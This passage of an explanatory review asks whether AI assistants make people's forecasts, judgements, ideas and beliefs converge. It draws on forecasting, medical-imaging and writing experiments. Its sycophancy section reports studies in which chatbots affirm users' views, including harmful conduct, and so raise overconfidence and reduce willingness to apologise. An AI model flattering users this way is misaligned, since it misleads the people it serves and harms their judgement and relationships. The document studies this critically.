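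The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and each model's errors had a correlation of about 0.75 with Gemini's, for an average of 0.77. Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty. The average hardly changed (0.78).

Spiro contrasts this correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but he took that range from other research, and the comparison probably overstates the difference. Suppose two strangers forecast whether a fair coin will land heads, and each says 50%, give or take about 20 points at random. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though they share no bias, because both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. Part of Spiro's 0.77 must likewise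 come from events that nobody could have foreseen. To find out how much comes from similarities between the models, he would need forecasts from individual people on the same questions.

All three models overestimated the probability of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, since it is unlikely to be due to chance over 568 questions.

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) compared people and language models on the same news headlines. The headlines were about differences between men and women, young and old people, or white and African American people. Half were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the two groups. People in an earlier experiment and 18 models from seven companies judged how likely each headline was to be real.

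To measure how far two judges' mistakes overlapped, Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic:

**Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)**

Q is 0 if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 if at least one judge is never wrong when the other is right. Suppose each judge is right on 60 of 100 headlines. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 36 and both wrong on 16. If they are both right on 50 and both wrong on 30, Q is 0.875.

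The average Q was 0.387 between people and 0.855 between models. Q tends to be larger than an ordinary correlation. For judges who are right 60% of the time, those averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.20 and 0.56. By that estimate, eight models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges, and eight people to between three and four. The models' mistakes overlapped much more than people's did, but the difference was smaller than Spiro's comparison suggests.

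Averaging can also spread a bias. Only a minority of the models showed a significant bias on the altered headlines about men and women, but the average of all the models did. The models that seemed unbiased presumably leaned slightly in the same direction, and averaging removed the random variation that had hidden their bias.

Models that give different answers may still share errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors from spread among the estimates. If one model gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, their estimates differ widely, but both are too high if the event doesn't happen.

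Some indirect evidence suggests that different companies' models don't share all their errors. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different frontier models reviewed one another's work, but not when three copies of the same model did. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same difference between mixed groups and groups of copies. If the different models had been interchangeable, the mixed groups should have gained as little as the copies. However, the review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that one such study did not directly measure whether the mixed groups' errors were less alike.

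Spiro's three models are now old, and they were weaker forecasters than the Metaculus community. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the community's combined forecast. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. Some groups of models have done better. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the combined forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions did not differ significantly from those of 925 people, although so few questions would reveal only a large difference.

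*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reported a tournament in predicting how well new ventures would do. The best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed both the combined predictions of the human evaluators and those of all 20 models. Choosing the best model after seeing the results exaggerates its skill. But as models improve, M in the formula above falls, and consulting them becomes less likely to harm the crowd's average, even if their errors remain just as similar.

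### Whether forecasters absorbed the models' errors

Correlated models can harm a crowd's judgement only if they influence its members. Spiro looked for signs of this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, he compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether the community had moved toward the three models' predictions.

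The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the models' predictions (r = 0.20). To separate this from rational updating toward the truth, Spiro used a regression that also included the distance between the first forecast and the eventual outcome. After that adjustment, the community had moved about 2% of the way toward the models' predictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% away to 7% toward.

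This is weak evidence that forecasters resisted the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found, and Spiro estimates that it would have needed about 500 questions. If one forecaster in five had given a model's prediction a weight of 0.3, the average would have moved by about 6%, a shift too small for the study to rule out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and motivated, and the site combines their forecasts using a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly shift.

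A more basic problem is that the community's second forecast dates from early 2023, before any of the three models existed. Anyone who used ChatGPT then was consulting an older model, whose predictions Spiro did not collect. His test works only if that model made much the same mistakes as its successors.

Spiro also asked whether people and models were biased on the same topics. He divided questions into five categories, such as economics and technology, and compared the models' average error with the community's in each. The two patterns were very similar for questions that resolved before ChatGPT (r = 0.87), but not for later ones (r = −0.28). He concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, and that the danger is that a model would confirm people's mistakes and make them harder to correct, rather than introduce new ones.

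If that is right, it counts against the optimistic case in the example, where the model's error was unrelated to the one people shared. But each correlation is based on five data points, and the change between the two periods was not significant (p = 0.92). Only 60 of the questions came from the later period, and the health category had six.

Some of the early similarity may also be due to chance. If several technology events unexpectedly failed to happen, everyone who forecast them will seem to have been too optimistic about technology. Spiro gives a single model bias for each category, apparently based on both periods together, and more than three quarters of those questions came from the earlier period. The same unexpected outcomes therefore affected the model bias and the earlier human forecasts more than they affected the later ones, so similarity could drop even if people forecast in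 the same way.

### A good assistant and a bad one

Spiro recommends an experiment that assigns some forecasters an AI assistant and measures the effect. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar experiment, one of the few to measure both individual and crowd error after people consulted a language model.

In November 2023, researchers asked 991 people six questions about the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and what the dollar would be worth in roubles. They randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. They instructed the good assistant, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The bad assistant ran on the same model, but they instructed it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen.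 The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

Schoenegger and colleagues planned to include all six questions. They found that one, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, had changed the results, so they repeated the analysis without it. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
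| Crowd error, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individual error, without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd error, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Excluding the bitcoin question, the bad assistant made individuals about 30% more accurate on average but nearly doubled the crowd's error, as the conformity argument predicts. When the researchers asked the bad assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%. People who used it would have tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts couldn't remove the error.

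The bad assistant had the opposite effect on the bitcoin question. Many people in the other two groups gave answers that were far too low, possibly because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer from people with the bad assistant was five orders of magnitude higher and much closer to the truth. The assistant's advice was wrong by more than half, but it still reduced the large error that people shared without it.

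The result for crowds therefore depends on whether one of the six questions is included. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop that question after seeing the data, and they conclude that the effect on crowds is unclear. Their narrow confidence intervals reflect only the choice of participants, and the results could have been very different with another six questions.

The crowd measure is also ambiguous. The researchers describe it as the accuracy of the median forecast, but their account of the calculation could also mean the median of people's individual errors, which would describe a typical member rather than the crowd. Because everyone had some kind of chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how an unaided crowd would have done.

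The good assistant did not visibly harm the crowd's forecasts in either analysis. This result is more relevant to ordinary use, since few people would choose an assistant designed to forecast badly.

### Simulated committees of trainee doctors

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studied the same question with a more accurate adviser and answers doctors had already confirmed. The 576 participants were medical trainees at a large Chinese hospital who had no experience of reading scans. After a lecture and a workshop, each judged whether the lung nodules in 30 CT scans were cancerous. The AI was a program trained to estimate the probability of cancer, not a language model. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the researchers told participants it could be wrong.

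To see how the trainees would do as a group, He and colleagues formed every possible committee of three from people in the same condition and counted the majority's answer. The members never met. For each committee, the researchers also calculated an independence benchmark, which is how often the majority would be right if the three members' errors were unrelated. When all three are right with probability p, it is

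**3p² − 2p³**

At 77.8% individual accuracy, the benchmark is 87.4%. The researchers call the gap between the benchmark and the committees' actual accuracy the dependence penalty. It measures the accuracy a committee loses because its members tend to be wrong about the same scans.

| When people had AI | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Independence benchmark | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
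| *Study 1, all 30 scans* | | | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While judging the scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| *Study 2, last 15 scans, all judged without AI* | | | | |
| Never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 |
| On the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 |
| In the workshop only, with less detail | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 |

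The penalty was about 5 points even among people who never had AI, because some scans were hard for everyone and they had all attended the same lecture. A shared adviser that is right about those scans removes errors that people had in common. In Study 1, people who had the AI while judging scans became more accurate individually, and their committees' accuracy rose even more.

Committees could do better than the AI because their members didn't simply copy it. In the group that had AI only while judging scans, people rejected its answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. If they had always copied it, every person and every committee would have been right on the same 25 scans (83.3%), and voting would have added nothing. Committees whose members had AI in both phases were right 88.8% of the time.

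Study 2 tested whether the benefit lasted. People who had the AI for the first 15 scans were about 10 points more accurate on the last 15, which they judged alone, than people who had never had it. Their committees were 11 points more accurate. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, by contrast, people kept making the biased AI's errors after it was gone. The AI in He and colleagues' study was mostly right, and people could compare its answer with the scan in front of them.

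The two groups that had AI only in the workshop come closer to fitting the conformity argument. Their members all learned from the same examples with the same AI labels. They became more accurate, but their penalty was slightly higher than for people who never had AI. Their committees still did better than those without AI, so the greater similarity of their errors cancelled only part of the gain.

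Those increases of 1.3 and 0.6 points in the penalty may be due to chance. He and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for every difference in the penalty, but they based these tests on 5,000 sets of committees drawn from the same participants. Drawing more sets would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants or scans.

It is also unclear whether early use of the AI made people's errors more varied, as the researchers conclude. For each scan a person got wrong, they counted how many others in the same group of 80 also got it wrong. In Study 2, the average fell from 31.9 without AI to 18.4 with early AI, but it also falls when people make fewer mistakes. If mistakes had been spread randomly across scans, the averages would have been about 17.5 and 9.7. The actual averages are 1.8 and 1.9 times as high, so mistakes were about equally concentrated on particular scans in both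 groups.

A rough estimate from the same counts, however, puts the correlation between two people's errors at 0.23 without AI and 0.12 with early use of the AI. Whether errors became more varied therefore depends on the measure, although the gain in committee accuracy does not. Neither measure suggests that early use of the AI made errors much more alike.

### Adding the model's answer once

In the invented example, the crowd's average depends only on the model's total weight, whether people mix the model's estimate into their own answers or somebody adds it at the end. But an organiser who has the separate answers can choose the weight that is best for the crowd, while people who consult the model choose weights to suit themselves. With a shared human error, the best weight would reduce the crowd's error to 7.1, compared with 8.75 when everyone gives the model's estimate half the weight.

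Abels and Lenaerts tried several ways of combining the separate answers of groups of eight. In the mixed groups, people and models judged the headlines independently. The table shows how often each group was right with a simple average and with weights that a program learned for each type of headline.

| Group of eight | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
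| People and models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models with high benchmark scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and models with high benchmark scores | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Adding people to randomly chosen models did not help when all the answers were simply averaged, because the people were less accurate than the models and their more varied mistakes did not quite make up for it. Once the program had learned whose answers to trust on which topics, groups of people did better than groups of models, and mixed groups did best. But learning these weights requires past questions with known answers, which a crowd facing a new kind of problem doesn't have. GPT-4o alone was right 72.1% of the time, more often than any of the simple averages. All these results come from one set of headlines and from models that newer ones have since replaced.

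Combining human and model predictions can also make them less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found that the best model's predictions were more accurate alone than when combined with those of the best human evaluator.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler procedure that needs no learned weights. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

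The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They compared it with the decisions people had made after seeing the AI's advice. The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from that extra person, since the people who received advice decided alone.

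The difference arose when the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The second person often erred on the same cases as the AI. Because the AI was right on 77% of all cases, the procedure gained more correct answers than it lost.

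When the AI was wrong, however, the independent procedure was right 17 percentage points less often than people without AI and 12 points less often than people who saw its advice. One hospital could reasonably accept that in exchange for fewer errors overall. If many hospitals used the same AI in this way, each would make fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining mistakes would be the same in every hospital. A patient who sought a second opinion elsewhere would then be more likely to get the same wrong answer.

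## Whether assistants move people toward a shared view or confirm their own

Most questions that people put to groups, such as whether a school board should ban phones, cannot be checked the way a diagnosis can eventually be checked against a biopsy. Researchers cannot count errors on these questions, so they measure how alike people's answers become.

Similar wording, similar ideas and similar beliefs are different things. Suppose ten board members write memos on phone policy. If they all have an assistant polish their prose, the memos may sound alike but recommend ten different policies. Asking the assistant what to propose may result in the same proposals, though members may not believe in what they copied. Similar beliefs would show in how the members later vote without the assistant.

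Much of the evidence for convergence concerns wording. Sourati and colleagues, for example, cite research that found writing styles became less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals. That leaves open whether the people writing there also had fewer ideas or agreed more.

### Metaphors for a boring class

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 644 people were asked to invent metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class ever, and to explain in a sentence why each metaphor fitted. Some people worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and could copy, adapt or ignore them. The rest had to think of a metaphor themselves, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations of it.

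To measure variety, Dong and Yakura used a program that turns each metaphor into a vector, a list of numbers. Vectors for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The researchers then compared each metaphor with the average of all the others that people in the same condition had written about the same experience:

**similarity of a metaphor = cos(its vector, the average of the other vectors)**

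The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A higher average means a less varied set of metaphors.

| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explained the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors were significantly more alike when AI had suggested some (p < 0.001), but not when it had only supplied explanations (p = 0.52). Even with AI suggestions, they were far from identical. Among native speakers, the average similarity between two metaphors picked at random rose from about 0.18 to 0.21. These averages are estimated by squaring the similarity measure, which is roughly accurate for a large set.

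The difference likely arose because GPT-4o had only the question, which was the same for everyone, when it suggested metaphors. Its explanations also drew on each writer's own metaphor, and those already differed.

Dong and Yakura also had three other models answer the questions in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and native language. At normal settings, each model's metaphors were more alike than those of any human group, including the people who had seen AI suggestions.

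The experiment can't show whether thinking of a metaphor first is enough to preserve variety, because the people who did so never saw any alternatives from the AI. A further condition could have tested this by showing them five other metaphors after they had written their own. Dong and Yakura cite earlier work in which people kept more original ideas if they used a language model only after thinking alone.

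When the researchers compared the metaphors together with their explanations, people who had received only AI explanations also gave significantly more similar answers than people without AI. Dong and Yakura interpret this as a convergence in style. But an explanation gives a reason why the metaphor fits, and the vectors are meant to represent meaning, so people may have ended up with similar reasons as well as similar phrasing.

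Writers still had an incentive to use the AI's ideas. A separate panel of 351 people rated the answers from 0 to 100 without knowing whether AI had helped. Answers from people who had seen AI metaphors scored 3 to 4 points higher for aptness and quality of explanation. Among native speakers, they also scored nearly 5 points higher for novelty and surprise.

A group that needs only one good idea might therefore gain from AI suggestions even though it has a narrower set to choose from. Dong and Yakura say the most creative metaphors gained little or nothing. For novelty and surprise, their figures support this only for non-native speakers, since native speakers' ratings at the 90th percentile rose by 4.5 points. The loss of variety matters more to a group that wants to combine ideas or can't yet tell which one is best.

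### One assistant or two

If ideas become alike because everyone gets them from one assistant, adding a second might keep them more varied. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking people to write a short argumentative essay and a short creative one, in about five minutes each. Some had no assistant, some had one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) that commented as they wrote, and some had both models in different roles. On argumentative essays, for instance, one model raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

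The researchers had another language model reduce each essay to three to five key points, then measured the average similarity between the points in different essays on the same question.

| | Similarity of ideas | Essay quality compared with no assistant (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.735 | |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two specialised assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

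Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair preserved more diverse ideas than the single assistant, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.065). Using one assistant made ideas more alike than using none (p = 0.033), though this is modest evidence given three comparisons. The researchers also excluded 41% of recruits, mostly for reasons such as failed attention checks and very short essays, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the assistants.

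If using two assistants did keep people's ideas more varied, it is unclear why, because the pair differed from the single assistant in both the number of models and their roles. Using different companies' models doesn't seem to be enough, since the people with one assistant were divided between Claude and GPT-5.2 and their ideas were still the most alike of the three groups. The specialised roles may have mattered more, but people with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

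### When the text changes sides

An assistant can also change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 let it write a large part of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI.

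Access to the assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion may be more likely both to let the assistant write their essay and to end up with a neutral one. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues say the essays failed to convey what users thought, but their questionnaires covered AI, creativity and writing preferences, not views about money. Heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with the essays as people who had written alone.

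In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues removed the author's choices altogether. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with comments from a human expert and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to models from three companies and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The models made larger changes than the students did, and models from all three companies moved the essays in much the same direction, while the students' small changes went in many different directions.

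Some of that common direction is in tone, since the models also cut pronouns and added adjectives. But positions could change too, and Abdulhai and colleagues report a drift toward support for self-driving cars. In one example, a student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. When Claude Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it changed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. Such examples show that an edit can reverse a reason, but not how often this happens or whether the student would have noticed and corrected it.

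### Whether writers come to believe it

In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether writing suggestions from a language model can change people's opinions as well as what they write. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The model influenced what they wrote, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards also leaned toward the favoured answer.

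This is evidence that people changed their beliefs and not just what they wrote. But because the researchers chose the model's slant, the result can't show which way an ordinary assistant shifts people's views, or whether it shifts everyone's the same way. An assistant can also fail to persuade, as the single chat agent did in Song and colleagues' experiment.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

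An assistant makes beliefs more alike only if it pushes different people toward the same view. Many chatbots instead tend to affirm whatever the user already thinks or has done, which is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who suspects films are getting longer and asks a chatbot whether they are. The chatbot will probably agree, and it will probably also agree with someone who suspects they are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training on human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly.

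The main experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which a team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky published in *Science* in 2026. They tested 11 models on requests for advice and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. Their university reports that on average the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did (Stanford University, 2026). When users described harmful behaviour, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

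Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI. Some participants discussed dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which other users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Parshall reports in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. The Decoder adds that a single interaction made people less willing to repair the relationship.

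According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be part of the explanation. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy. A more neutral, machine-like tone did not remove the effect, and neither did telling people that the answer came from an AI.

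Comparing a sycophantic AI with another kind of AI can't show on its own whether the first made people more certain, the second made them less certain, or both. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and someone reluctant to apologise straight after a flattering conversation might still do so the next day.

Quarrels between friends also differ from the questions that committees and electorates decide. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied closer examples in three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 people and four language models. They found that sycophantic chatbots made people more overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning that people's preference for such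 chatbots could create "echo chambers". The work was still an unreviewed preprint when PsyPost described it.

The effects may also build up with use. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI offered immediate emotional support, but over time participants found dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. The studies concerned close relationships, but if something similar happened among colleagues, they might discuss fewer of their opinions with people who would disagree.

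### Divided and more certain

These results raise an objection to the third step of the conformity argument, that different people receive similar output. A sycophantic model's output depends on the user's existing view.

If two colleagues blame each other for a failed project and each describes the dispute to the same chatbot, it may tell both that they are in the right and leave them further apart. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases.

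Suppose people rate a policy from −5 to +5, half of them at −2 and half at +2. If an assistant moves everyone halfway toward a shared view at zero, they end at −1 and +1, and the variance of their opinions falls from 4 to 1. If it instead confirms their existing views and each person moves one point further from zero, they end at −3 and +3, and the variance rises to 9. The average stays at zero in both cases, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect.

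Entrenchment would also harm groups, but in a different way, by making it harder for a committee to reach a decision. Its members would be surer of themselves and less inclined to consider one another's side. Dissent would survive, since nobody would have been talked out of it, and a poll's result might hardly change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

The objection has limits, because a chatbot can only confirm a view that the user has and reveals. People who ask it about an unfamiliar policy in the same way all get its default answer. One assistant could therefore move undecided people toward a shared view while hardening the views of people who had already decided. In a committee whose members all leaned the same way at the start, confirmation would strengthen the consensus, and an observer might mistake that for conformity.

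### Different sides, the same reasons

Defenders of the conformity argument can also reply that people who disagree may still draw on the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on 195 debate questions from the *New York Times*. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, models from five companies all recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this.

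The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The newspaper invited its contributors, and its editors presumably looked for people who would say different things. Kim and colleagues also chose one representative argument for each model, which hides any variation between a model's repeated answers. When they asked for a diverse set of essays, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. A typical model still missed about half of the distinct arguments people made.

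The result more relevant to sycophancy comes from essays that made the same main argument. In those essays, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of models'. Kim and colleagues also gave the models a writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. This is close to what a sycophantic assistant does when it helps someone defend an opinion. The models' supporting arguments became more varied, but were still less varied than people's.

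No person chose or rejected anything in these essays, so they show what models offer but not what users would accept. Dong and Yakura's experiment comes closer to testing what users accept. When people thought of their own metaphors and let AI explain them, the metaphors stayed varied but the explanations became more alike. Similarly, people could keep their own conclusions but borrow AI's reasons for them.

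Abdulhai and colleagues compared human-written peer reviews with reviews that a detection program attributed to AI, for the same papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. They also put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on matters such as reproducibility and scalability. Two reviewers who relied on AI could therefore disagree about a paper while judging it by the same standards. However, the conference had banned AI-written reviews, so the people who submitted them may already have been less careful reviewers.

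Shared reasons would affect a group's deliberation even if its members still disagreed. If everyone arrives with the same four arguments, two for each side, they have few new arguments to offer each other. An AI-written group statement could make the lack of variety harder to notice by presenting those arguments as the full range of opinion.

### Telling the outcomes apart

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by recording the positions, reasons and certainty of people on both sides of a disputed question before they use an assistant, and again some days later without it.

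| What the assistant does | Gap between positions | Certainty | Overlap in reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves people toward a shared view | Shrinks | Could go either way | Grows |
| Confirms each person's view | Stays or widens | Rises | Little change |
| Confirms views with stock arguments | Stays or widens | Rises | Grows, mainly within each side |

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to assign people at random to work without AI, with an ordinary assistant, or with an assistant instructed not to flatter. They should also analyse people with no initial opinion separately, because they have no view for an assistant to confirm. Otherwise, if undecided people moved together while committed people moved apart, the overall spread of opinion could look unchanged.

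Most experiments so far fill in only part of this table. Dong and Yakura measured ideas but not beliefs, and the *Science* experiments measured how sure people were that they were right in a dispute. Neither set out to test whether people on opposite sides of a public question end up giving the same reasons. Asking people to write those reasons in their own words, with the assistant closed, would help distinguish arguments they have adopted from sentences they have only pasted.
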